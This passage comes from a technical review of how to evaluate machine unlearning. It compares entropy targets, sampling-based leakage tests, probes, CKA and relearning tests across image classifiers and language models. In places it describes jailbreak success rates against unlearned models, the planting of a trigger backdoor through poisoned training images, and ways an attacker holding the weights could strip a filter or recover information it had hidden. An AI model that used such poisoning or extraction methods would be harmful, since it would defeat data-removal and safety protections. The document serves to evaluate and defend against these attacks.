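| Model | Forgetting | Knowledge of other people | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.304 | 0.615 | 0.511 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.897 | 0.244 | 0.074 |
| NPO | 0.676 | 0.214 | 0.000 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.931 | 0.490 | 0.485 |
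| Trained to refuse | 0.824 | 0.531 | 0.336 |

This is good evidence that flattening predictions does less damage than gradient ascent or NPO. Flattening also kept its advantage when the researchers deleted the invented authors in ten rounds of 1% each, which made most competing models nearly useless. But the forgetting score is one minus the average of five measures, most of which compare the model's answers with the correct ones. Gibberish scores well on this, so a high score is evidence that the model doesn't disclose the information, but not that it is equivalent to a model retrained without it.

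### Flattening only the likeliest tokens

Lowering the probability of one answer doesn't necessarily make a model more uncertain, because the model may become confident in another answer instead. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and training pushes the first to zero. If all of its probability moves to the second, the probabilities become 0, 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 0.39 nats to 0.20.

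Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, make this argument for raising entropy, but they consider it wasteful to flatten the whole vocabulary. A model usually chooses between a few likely candidates, and the first token or two of a name often settle the rest. Their method, PALU, finds the sensitive phrases in each answer and acts only on the first few tokens of each phrase. There it takes the K tokens that the original model considered likeliest and minimises

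(1/K) · Σ (z_i − c)²,

where z_i is the logit of candidate i and c is a common target value. A separate term keeps predictions for ordinary words close to the original model's, and the later tokens of a sensitive phrase get no training at all.

When the task was to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, PALU scored better on both forget quality and usefulness than PDU, a method that maximises entropy over the whole vocabulary. Forget quality is a p-value from a test of whether the unlearned and retrained models behave differently on the forget set, so higher is better. In Llama-2-7B, PALU's forget quality was 0.71 and PDU's was 0.002. The original model's usefulness was 0.628, and it fell to 0.624 with PALU and 0.511 with PDU. The differences were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where PALU scored 0.92 for forget quality and 0.616 for usefulness, and PDU scored 0.52 and 0.571.

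A model like this would fail a test for uniform outputs. If ten candidates share all the probability equally, the entropy is 2.30 nats, 22% of the maximum for Llama 2. The average entropy over a whole answer would hardly change, because most positions keep their original predictions. An evaluator would have to measure entropy among the leading candidates at the first tokens of the sensitive phrases.

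Partial flattening also leaves the correct token open to recovery by repeated sampling. If it is one of ten equal candidates, a single sample has a 10% chance of producing it, and 64 samples have a 99.9% chance of producing it at least once. A low target value c reduces this risk by moving probability to tokens outside the group. Since PALU doesn't train the later tokens of a phrase, someone who knows or guesses an author's first name might also get the surname from the model.

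### Forgetting everything outside one subject

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, apply the uniform target much more widely. Listing every harmful output a model could produce is difficult, so they list what it should keep, such as medicine, and try to flatten its predictions on everything else. To get a broad sample of what the model has learned, they have it generate 40,000 short exchanges, each with an invented user message and a reply. They then train it towards uniform predictions on that text, while training it normally on medical questions and answers.

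They also use a test to decide whether the model has "forgotten" how to respond to a given input. The model writes 256 tokens, and the test calculates the KL divergence from uniform at 32 randomly chosen positions. With V as the size of the vocabulary, the score is

|mean KL − ln V|,

and the threshold is 5.0. By the KL identity, the mean KL is ln V minus the mean entropy, so the score is simply the mean entropy. It is close to zero for a confident response and reaches its maximum, ln V, for a uniform one. Inputs *above* the threshold must therefore count as forgotten. The formula is easy to misread as a distance from uniform, and anyone who flagged low scores would get the test backwards.

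The threshold of 5 nats is also far from uniformity. The Llama 3.2 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so their maximum entropy is 11.76 nats, and the threshold is 43% of that. A model choosing evenly between about 148 tokens at each position would reach it. Responses over the threshold were nearly always gibberish, so the test does detect when the model's writing breaks down. Lowering the threshold to 3 or 1 barely changed how often harmful requests succeeded, but that comparison didn't measure how many legitimate medical questions the lower thresholds would block.

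The test averages entropy over the whole response, so it could also miss a disclosure at the start. If the first 20 tokens have an entropy of 0 nats and the other 236 have an entropy of 11, the expected score is about 10.1. Users of the researchers' own system wouldn't see those 20 tokens, because it replaces the whole response with the sentence "I can't answer the instruction." But someone with the weights could remove that filter and read them.

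With the filter in place, Sasaki and colleagues tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, exclusive unlearning on everything but medicine reduced the success rates of two sets of jailbreaks from 52.5% and 51.1% to 0.0% and 0.3%. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. Ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples left jailbreak success rates of 21.0% and 22.9%, apparently because a jailbreak makes a harmful request look more like an ordinary one.

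The treatment also removed most of the model's other abilities. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a larger model that got the same treatment, went from answering 71.3% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly to 0.4%. The models often still responded normally to ordinary inputs close to medicine, such as questions about health or biology. Forgetting everything outside a subject therefore doesn't produce a sharp boundary, and an evaluator should test inputs at different distances from the retained material.

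### How uncertain a retrained model is

As the Tiny-ImageNet results showed, a retrained model can recognise many individual photographs that it never saw, so its predictions for them are usually not uniform. Uniform predictions should be most likely when a whole class is removed, because the retrained network has seen no examples of that class.

In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) examined a network retrained on CIFAR-10 without one class. It never labeled pictures of that class correctly, and it was much less certain about them than the original network had been. But it still assigned most of them to particular other classes, near the edges of those classes, rather than guessing at random. A network trained without trucks, for instance, might well mistake a truck for a car.

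They compared the entropies of the networks' predictions on the deleted pictures. Fine-tuning with random labels, which is close to training for uniform outputs, raised the entropy well above the retrained network's. Their own method came closer to the retrained network. It changes the pixels of each deleted picture in the direction that raises the loss, then fine-tunes the network to give the unchanged picture the class that the original network predicts for the changed one. The comparison only plots distributions for one kind of deletion, so it can't give a general figure for how uncertain a network should be. It does show that pushing outputs toward uniform can raise entropy too far, even when a whole class is deleted.

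When retraining takes too much compute, the next best reference is usually the original model's behaviour on similar examples that it never trained on. Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LoTUS* that a classifier memorises extra information about the pictures it trained on, but can use only its general knowledge on unseen ones. Their method therefore raises the model's uncertainty about the forget set only to the level it already shows on unseen pictures.

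They also designed an evaluation score that needs no retrained model. Its correlation with a similar score that does use one was 0.92, which suggests that unseen data can be a good substitute. But the substitution only works under certain conditions:

- The unseen examples must be as difficult as the deleted ones. In the airplane experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues, retrained networks classified only about half of the unusual airplanes correctly, so ordinary test airplanes would have made a poor reference.
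- The retain set must still contain examples of the class. If all the cats are gone, the original model's predictions for unseen cats show what a model that knows about cats would do.
- The forget set shouldn't be too large. In the experiments by Khosrowshahli and colleagues, retraining without 10% of the data gave 94.3% accuracy on test images, and retraining without half of it gave 79.7%. The original model's confidence would be too high a target in the second case.

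The last condition may help explain why neither of their two targets was consistently better. With 10% of the data to forget, their best held-out version classified 93.5% of the forget set correctly, close to the retrained model's 94.3%. With 50% to forget, it classified 98.0% correctly, compared with the retrained model's 80.5%. The best uniform version was closer, at 88.8%.

Spartalis and colleagues match accuracy instead of entropy because it is easier to measure. They justify this with Fano's inequality, which implies that a model with few errors can't be very uncertain. The reverse doesn't follow, because a model can make many errors and be confident about all of them. Two classifiers can also have the same 90% accuracy while one typically gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.60. An evaluator should compare both accuracy and entropy with the reference.

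### Uncertainty that gives the deletion away

Unusual uncertainty about particular people or pictures can reveal that someone asked for a deletion, as can accuracy that falls too far. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, studied how much an outsider who had not seen the original model could learn from an image classifier after a whole class was removed. Unusually low confidence and high entropy both helped identify the missing class. These signals also worked on models retrained from scratch, so removing a class can leave a trace even when the deletion is perfect.

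The risk depends on the attacker's access. The researchers scored each attack by the share of classes it correctly labelled as deleted or retained. With one class deleted, an attacker who had the weights and used entropy scored 98.5%, but one who could only send queries scored 77%. Each dataset had ten classes, so labelling every class "retained" would have scored 90%. The 98.5% score is therefore strong evidence of a leak, while the 77% score is weak evidence.

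High entropy on a deleted class indicates over-forgetting only when it is clearly above the retrained model's on the same inputs. A membership inference attack can also reveal over-forgetting. If it labels far fewer deleted records as training data when run against the unlearned model than against the retrained one, the unlearned model's outputs on those records are unusual, and an attacker may be able to exploit that.

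### A flat prediction can still contain the answer

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, but not which answer is most likely. Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives the correct token a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among the rest. Its entropy is 99.5% of the maximum, but the correct token is still 323 times as likely as any other, so a program that always picks the most likely token would choose it.

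Something similar may have happened in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Khosrowshahli and colleagues, where the best uniform version still classified nearly all of the forget set correctly when that set was 10% of the data. Evaluators should therefore report the rank of the correct answer alongside entropy. For a classifier, this means measuring accuracy. For a language model, they can record how often the correct token is the most likely, or among the ten most likely, at the positions that matter.

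The opposite mistake is to check only the most likely answer. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, but chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. An answer that never appears under greedy decoding may therefore appear when a chatbot is asked the same question a few times.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk. One of its test questions asks for the new number of Poland's bus route 666 to Hel, which is 669. A model trained with NPO to unlearn the article answered with nonsense under greedy decoding, but at least one of 64 randomly sampled responses contained 669.

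If S₁, …, S_k are the scores of k independent responses, where a higher score means a closer match with the forgotten answer, they define

leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k).

Generating exactly k responses and taking the highest score gives a noisy estimate. It's better to generate a larger number n, such as 200, and work out what a random selection of k would contain. When each response either leaks or doesn't, and c of the n responses leak, the estimate is

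1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

If 4 of 200 responses leak the answer, for example, a response picked at random from the 200 has a 2% chance of revealing it, and a batch of 64 picked without replacement has a 79% chance.

They applied this to a small Llama model that had unlearned some of the TOFU authors, using a second model to judge whether each response implied the correct answer:

| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
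|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model was never trained on the answers but still produced them 62% of the time when given 128 attempts, so the rise for NPO is less alarming than it looks. Some questions have only a few plausible answers, and repeated guesses will eventually include the right one. (In the bus example, a retrained model also produced 669.) The evidence that NPO left some information behind is the gap between the two models, which grows from 0.04 for one response to 0.12 for 128.

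RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, samples responses from the current model in each round of training and adds any leaking responses to the forget set. The researchers aim for a score near zero, which is the right goal for non-disclosure. But a score of 0.041 is much too low for retraining equivalence, because a model that had never seen these authors would guess correctly far more often.

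The results depend heavily on the sampling settings. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Leakage rose sharply with more attempts when top-p was 1, but hardly rose when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, because the model could almost never choose an unlikely token. A test should use settings at least as permissive as any that an attacker could choose, and anyone with the weights can choose any settings.

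Sampling can also reveal more than the entropy at one position suggests. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example where the first sensitive token was unlikely, but once the model had produced it, the model predicted the following tokens with high confidence. An evaluator can check for this by supplying the first token of the answer the model was meant to forget and measuring the entropy of the next few tokens. If the entropy drops sharply in the unlearned model but not in a retrained one, the unlearned model probably still has the rest of the answer.

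### When silence is the aim

Uniform output can still be the right behaviour if a developer wants a model not to answer questions on a subject. A hospital's medical assistant doesn't need to answer questions about explosives, whether or not a model retrained without some list of documents could have answered them. In such cases, the objection that retrained models don't produce uniform outputs doesn't apply. Yuan and colleagues argue similarly about personal data, where they consider a confidently invented answer more harmful than an obvious failure to answer.

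A model can avoid disclosing information without producing uniform outputs. If it has learned to reply "I don't know", it discloses nothing, but it may be almost certain of every word in that reply, which would put its entropy close to zero. Someone therefore has to read the responses to tell whether low entropy on the forget set reflects disclosure. In the experiment with 20 real people, the model trained to refuse had a lower forgetting score than the one trained for uniform outputs, but it kept more of its knowledge about other people and gave users readable answers.

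A model that has stopped answering questions on one topic also needs to be tested on others. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested an NPO-trained model on a multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous biology. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Without options, the model wrote gibberish, so its leakage was zero for any number of responses. Similar questions about harmless biology would show whether the model had stopped answering only the hazardous ones.

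An evaluator has good evidence that a model does not disclose the information on the tested inputs if its outputs are uniform at the sensitive positions, the correct answer has no special rank, and repeated sampling finds that answer no more often than chance would. The hidden layers may still hold the information, as they did in the airplane classifiers that recovered after random relabelling. The exclusive-unlearning models had a similar weakness. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of them on 400 general instruction examples, the success rate of attacks rose from almost nothing to about 40%. They concluded that the harmful abilities were suppressed rather than fully erased, and recommended the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

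## Comparing hidden layers with retrained models

An unlearned model can give the same outputs as a retrained one on every possible input and still retain all the information the original model contained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this by describing how to build such a model.

### Why matching outputs can't prove forgetting

For an input x, let h_f(x) be the list of activations in the original model's last hidden layer. Let g be any other model, such as a retrained one, with activations h_g(x) in its last hidden layer and logits V · h_g(x) + b. To build the new model, run both networks side by side, join their activations into one long list, and give every activation from the original model a weight of zero in the last layer:

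[V, 0] · [h_g(x); h_f(x)] + b = V · h_g(x) + b.

The new model has the same logits as g for every input, so every score that depends only on outputs is also the same, whether it measures accuracy, entropy or membership inference. But the new model's hidden layers still contain the original model's activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can assign zero weight to the activations from g and recover everything it could from the original model.

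They tried this on a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 3 as the digit to forget. The combined network produced exactly the same logits as the retrained network. They then trained a probe to predict whether each image was a 3. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that it explains, was 0.857 for the combined network and 0.837 for the original.

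The proof doesn't show that real unlearning methods behave like this, and no practical method attaches a disconnected copy of the original network. The proof also depends on being able to add hidden features. If an evaluator already knows the features and only the last layer's weights are unknown, outputs on enough different inputs determine those weights completely.

*Erased, but Not Gone* gives a similar proof that needs no extra units. When the last layer turns 512 activations into ten logits, the activations for the forget set can shift in many directions without changing the logits, but a probe can still detect the shift.

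Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 unlearning methods by using them to remove the digit 3. Almost all reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, so the differences between them appeared only with probes. A new last layer recognised 3s better after gradient-based methods than it did in retrained networks, and worse after edits that removed directions from a hidden layer. None of the heuristic methods matched the retrained networks on every probe.

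Outputs can still reveal that unlearning has failed. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines successful unlearning through a game. An attacker has the original model, the training data and the forget set, and receives two more models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained. Unlearning succeeds only if the attacker can't identify which is which better than chance.

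Two attacks that use only a model's outputs were tested on CIFAR-10 classifiers unlearned with four methods. One attack measured how far each model's predictions on noisy copies of the forget set had moved from the original model's, since the predictions of unlearned models usually moved less than those of retrained ones. The other used membership inference scores, which many methods had pushed below the retrained model's. The attacker correctly told unlearned models from retrained ones more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class.

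This standard is very strict. Brimhall and colleagues prove that a deterministic unlearning method always fails it when training is random, because an attacker can run the method on the original model and check which set of weights matches the result. A more practical standard is whether the unlearned model gives results like those of another retrained model on the measurements that matter.

### What score a probe should reach

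A probe score of zero is the wrong target, for the same reason that zero accuracy is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead retrain several models, each with a different random seed. They choose a probe in advance, apply it to the same layer of every model, and calculate

probe gap = |unlearned model's score − average score of the retrained models|.

They also report the range of the retrained scores. If the unlearned model scores above that range, it has kept information that retraining would have removed. If it scores below, the method has erased more than retraining would. The formula drops the sign, so an evaluator should report whether the model scored above or below the range.

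In one experiment they removed the class "cat" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The probe was a new last layer, fitted to the network's existing activations using correctly labelled pictures from all ten classes:

| Model | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on cats with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Retrained, five models | 0.0% | 65.8% (range 64.6–67.2%) |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 7.2% | 83.3% |
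| SalUn | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Projection edit | 3.3% | 0.0% |

SalUn finds the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set and trains them with random labels. The researchers used a simplified version of SalUn. The projection edit removes the directions in a layer's activations that best separate cat pictures from other pictures.

The retrained networks were trained without pictures of cats, but a new last layer could still recognise about two thirds of cats using features learned from other pictures. Like the retrained networks, the SalUn network had zero accuracy on cats with its own last layer, but cats were as easy to recognise from its hidden layer as from the original network's. The projection edit removed far too much, making cats much harder to recognise from the hidden layer than they were in the retrained networks.

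When there are only a few retrained models, a model can easily score outside their range by chance. If an evaluator has n retrained models and trains one more, the new one has a 2/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest or lowest. A perfectly unlearned model would therefore fall outside the range of five retrained models a third of the time, and outside the range of ten 18% of the time. Checking several layers makes this more likely to happen at least once. The evaluator therefore needs to consider how far outside the range the model falls. SalUn's score was 20 points above the highest retrained score, while the retrained scores spanned less than three points.

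A method could leave information in a layer that nobody probes, so every layer needs a score. In the MNIST experiment, a probe had an R² of only 0.014 at the layer that the projection edit changed, but 0.46 one layer later. This can happen because a least-squares linear probe depends on the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often for 3s and always 0 for other digits. Both averages are zero, so the probe can't distinguish the groups. A ReLU changes the values for 3s to 0 or 1, which average 0.5, so a linear probe after the ReLU can distinguish them.

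Probes of this kind suit classes and other groups with something in common. When the researchers chose the forget set at random, its average activations in the *original* network differed from the retain set's by about as much as chance would produce, so a probe for "forgotten or kept" would find almost nothing even before unlearning. For random records, they compared the network's confidence in each record's correct label with the retrained networks' confidence in it.

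### Comparing the arrangement of a whole layer

A probe looks for one kind of information. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. Put one network's activations in a table X, with a row for each picture and a column for each hidden unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other network to get Y. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (|XXᵀ| · |YYᵀ|),

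where ⟨ , ⟩ adds up the products of matching entries. Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similarly the network represents two pictures, so CKA is high when both networks treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. It ranges from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose network A has one unit, which gives four pictures the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and network B has one unit, which gives them 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their CKA is 0, because they group the pictures in unrelated ways. A third network with both units has a CKA of 0.71 with A and with B. Reordering a layer's units or multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, so it avoids the problem that made weight distance hard to interpret between separately trained networks.

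*Erased, but Not Gone* used CKA to compare seven unlearning methods with ten retrained ResNet-18 models. The forget set was the CIFAR-10 class "airplane", and the researchers measured the last hidden layer's response to it. They also trained a linear probe on all ten classes. Some of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
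| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 0.627 | 83.4% |

SSD scales down weights that are especially important for the forget set, and POUR-P edits only the last hidden layer. All three unlearning methods in the table look perfect when judged by accuracy. But SSD is barely closer to the retrained models by CKA than the original model is, and SCRUB is further away than the original.

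To check that these gaps were larger than the normal variation between retrained models, the researchers resampled the ten models 10,000 times and recalculated the range each time. All seven methods had a CKA outside the range every time. An additional retrained model, held out as a check, was outside it only 0.09% of the time. On another measure, though, the held-out model was outside the range 18% of the time, which their rule counts as inconclusive.

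The probe and CKA rank different methods as best. SCRUB nearly matches the retrained model on the probe but is furthest from it on CKA. POUR-P has the highest CKA of the three methods, but its hidden layers also make airplanes easiest for the probe to identify. Falling within the retrained range on one measure is therefore not enough to show that a model matches retrained ones, because another measure may still show a large difference.

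A low CKA also doesn't show what went wrong, since both leftover information and excessive damage lower it. UNSIR, another of the seven methods, had a CKA of 0.017, but its accuracy on the other nine classes had fallen to 27.6%, so the low score probably reflects general damage. With a probe, by contrast, a score above the range means something different from a score below it.

The researchers measured how unlearning moved the average activations, which helped explain what had gone wrong. For airplanes, SCRUB moved them in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine similarity of 0.925. For the other classes, the cosine similarity was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the held-out retrained model. SCRUB had therefore moved the activations for the retained images partly in the wrong direction, even though the model still classified 99% of those images correctly.

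CKA was much less useful in earlier layers. In the first three of the four layers measured, even the original model, which had forgotten nothing, had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained model. A high CKA in those layers is therefore not evidence of forgetting.

### A backdoor that survives below the output

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor, they found that early layers can matter a great deal. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a small white patch, to some training pictures and giving them all the same wrong label. The network then gives that label to any picture with the trigger. The researchers poisoned 450 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and assumed the defender had found only 45 of the poisoned ones.

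The right reference here is a clean model, trained without any of the 450 pictures. When only those 45 were removed, the retrained model still learned the trigger from the other 405, and the attack worked on 76% to 100% of pictures, depending on the trigger.

The defender's projection edit removed the directions that separated the 45 known pictures from clean ones, at either a middle layer or the last layer. The researchers then fitted a new last layer to the activations from just *before* the edit, using the poisoned training set:

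| Trigger | Layer edited | Attack success before the edit | Attack success after the edit | New last layer on earlier activations | Same test on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Middle | 94.6% | 1.5% | 81% | 4% |
| Blended noise | Last | 99.9% | 7.8% | 100% | 58% |
| Warped image | Middle | 77.1% | 5.5% | 44% | 4% |

The edit made the output look almost clean and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the earlier layers still represented the trigger. This was inevitable because an edit to one layer can't change the layers before it. The experiment therefore illustrates what an output test can miss, but it isn't evidence about unlearning methods in general.

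The results for SalUn are more informative because SalUn can change weights throughout the network. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 1.4%, but a new last layer on the network's final hidden activations brought the rate back to between 79% and 100%.

### Language models without a retrained reference

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) considered retraining language models too expensive, so in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* they compared the internals of each unlearned model with those of the original, using CKA and two other kinds of measurement.

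One measure uses principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It tracks whether the main direction rotated and how far the average activation moved in the plane of the original model's top two directions. The mean PCA distance is this movement averaged over layers. The other measure is Fisher information, estimated for each weight as the average squared gradient of the loss. A high value means the model's predictions are sensitive to that weight.

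After a single deletion request, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, but the model's hidden layers hardly changed. CKA with the original model was close to 1 in every layer, the main direction barely rotated, and the Fisher values shifted only slightly.

They then made 100 deletion requests in a row, which ruined the model's accuracy at every learning rate. The hidden layers showed which models had only been disrupted near the surface, as further training on the forgotten text confirmed:

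| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Forget-set accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

At the highest rate, CKA stayed low and the Fisher values stayed shifted towards zero after the further training. But that model also lost all its accuracy on the retain set, where its activations moved almost as far, by 121. The measurements can distinguish shallow from deep change, but without a retrained model they can't show that a deep change is the right one.

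Comparing the forget and retain sets helps show whether a change was targeted. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used a method that updates only the most influential weights. The mean PCA distance was 26.0 on the forget set and 8.4 on the retain set, so the change was at least concentrated on the right material. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after training on unrelated text. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is appropriate because this test never gave the model any of the forgotten text. The model had also lost 14 points of accuracy on the retain set. They conclude that no single measurement can certify lasting unlearning.

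### Cost and interpretation

The main objection to using retrained models is the computing they require, which grows with the size of the network. The ten small networks in *Erased, but Not Gone* took just under one hour of computing on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and the researchers reused them for all seven methods. Training even one large language model from scratch may be infeasible. If the data to be deleted came in during fine-tuning, a developer can repeat just the fine-tuning without it, starting from the base model, but this doesn't help with data from the original training.

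When retraining a reference model is impractical, comparing the unlearned model with the original can still show that a method has changed almost nothing. This works best for large forget sets. Correctly removing one phone number might leave CKA close to 1, because CKA reflects how a layer arranges many inputs, and removing one fact barely changes that arrangement.

Another objection is that a probe may learn the task itself. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so a high score could reflect what the probe learned from them and not what the network had stored. In the backdoor experiment, the clean model had never been trained on the noise trigger, but with a new last layer fitted to the poisoned pictures, it gave the backdoor response 58% of the time.

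Comparing with retrained models also addresses this objection, because they get the same probe and the same examples. Only the difference between the scores counts as evidence. The patch result, 81% against 4%, is therefore much stronger evidence of a stored trigger than the noise result, 100% against 58%, even though the noise score is higher. For the same reason, probe scores from different experiments aren't comparable. Retrained networks scored 65.8% for cats in one experiment above and 45.1% for airplanes in another, with different probes.

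A more serious objection is that a probe can read information the network doesn't use. In the network from the proof, the original activations don't affect any output, yet a probe recovers them perfectly. Jang and colleagues' test with birds, described earlier, comes closer to measuring use because it checks whether the later layers still respond when the bird features return.

A high probe score is therefore no reason to reject a claim of non-disclosure, but anyone with the weights can reconnect the unused information. After the last-layer edit in the backdoor experiment, one training step with eight poisoned images restored the attack's success rate to between 76% and 100%, while the rate for the clean model stayed at 2% or less.

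## Testing how quickly the information comes back

A relearning test trains a model a little further and measures how quickly supposedly forgotten material returns. Restoring the backdoor with eight poisoned images was a small test of this kind. If an unlearned model regains the material faster than a retrained model does with the same training, it must have kept something useful. For example, a network whose hidden layers still detect airplanes only has to learn to connect that signal to the right output, which takes much less training than learning to recognise airplanes from scratch.

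The retrained model is needed because a network with no trace of some material can still learn it. For example, suppose two language models score as follows on four-option questions during further training:

| Training steps | Unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 48% | 27% |
| 50 | 60% | 35% |
| 200 | 63% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 63% |

The accuracy gap is 21 points after 10 steps, but there is almost none at the start or after 1,000 steps. Evaluators should therefore record the whole curve, and repeat the measurement with several retrained models to see how much the curves vary by chance.

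Evaluators also need to try several learning rates, because a very low rate barely changes either model and a very high one damages both. They usually take the best accuracy across learning rates at each step. They need to run the same search on both models, because picking the best of many noisy scores raises the result slightly even for a model that has none of the information.

If an evaluator trains a model on the facts used to score it, the model may simply learn them again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some evaluations re-teach models this way, and recommend that evaluations add as little new information to the model as possible. One solution is to unlearn the whole forget set, then train the model on one part of it and score it on the rest.

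The retrained model's score on the forgotten facts may rise even when the fine-tuning data contains none of them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) found this in models that store a network of facts as lists of numbers. The right comparison is therefore with the retrained model's score after the same fine-tuning, not before it.

### From relearning time to independent facts

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) used an early version of this test, measuring how many passes over the forgotten images a network needed before its loss fell to a fixed threshold. One experiment removed a whole class from a small CIFAR-10 classifier. After gradient ascent, the network misclassified essentially every picture of that class and had a test error of 20.2%, close to a retrained network's 21.1%. It still relearned the class very quickly, even though the deletion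 looked almost perfect by those two measures.

Their own methods add noise to the weights. Networks treated this way took longer to relearn the class, closer to the time needed by a network never trained on it. But the noise also raised the error on retained images from zero to between 2% and 3%, so general damage to the network may account for some of the delay.

They also calculated an upper limit on the information about the deleted images that remained in the weights. In the simplest case, a method moves the weights to h and then adds noise with standard deviation σ to each one. If w′ is the result of retraining from the same random seed, the limit in nats is the average over seeds of

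|h − w′|² / (2σ²).

The limit is the squared weight distance from a retrained model, divided by twice the noise variance σ². With a distance of 10 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 5,000 nats, and doubling σ reduces it to 1,250.

In a toy problem with points on a plane, the limit fell below 1 nat. For 100 deleted CIFAR-10 images, it was about 33,400 nats with one method and 21,600 with the other. The labels of 100 images in ten classes amount to 230 nats, so limits this high can't rule out that the network still holds every label. The limit applies even to an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and can perform any calculation on the weights. A relearning test covers a much narrower attack but is more informative.

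Relearning time is hard to interpret without a retrained model to compare against, and retraining a large language model is often too expensive. If a model regains a fact after 50 steps of training on it, we can't tell whether that is fast. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, looked for a test that would avoid this problem. They consider a fact removed if the weights after unlearning don't depend on what the answer was. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training.

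To test this, they assembled facts that nobody could work out from one another and made the model unlearn all of them. They then trained it on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and scored it on the remaining 157. Since the training facts reveal nothing about the others, any large improvement has to come from information already in the weights. They tried six learning rates and calculated

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after this training / original model's accuracy after the same training.

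In 2024, they applied this to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, and training on incorrect answers. For knowledge from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This was strong evidence that the methods of the time mostly hid such knowledge.

The results were different for invented people, whose random birth years the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. A control model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training, where guessing would give 25%. Since the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, a model scoring 31.2% would have a recovery rate of at least 31%, so a rate below 35% is roughly what complete removal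 would produce.

Subtracting the control's accuracy makes the measure easier to read:

(unlearned − control) / (original − control).

If the original scores 60%, the unlearned model 53% and the control 28%, the plain recovery rate is 88% and the corrected rate is 78%.

In an earlier version of the birthday experiment, the researchers could recover the birthdays after unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* explains that the first dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays. After the researchers fixed this, they could no longer recover the birthdays (except, according to the final paper, after RMU). Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so the changes are easier to reverse. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks like TOFU, which also rely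 on such facts.

### Models that never learned the material

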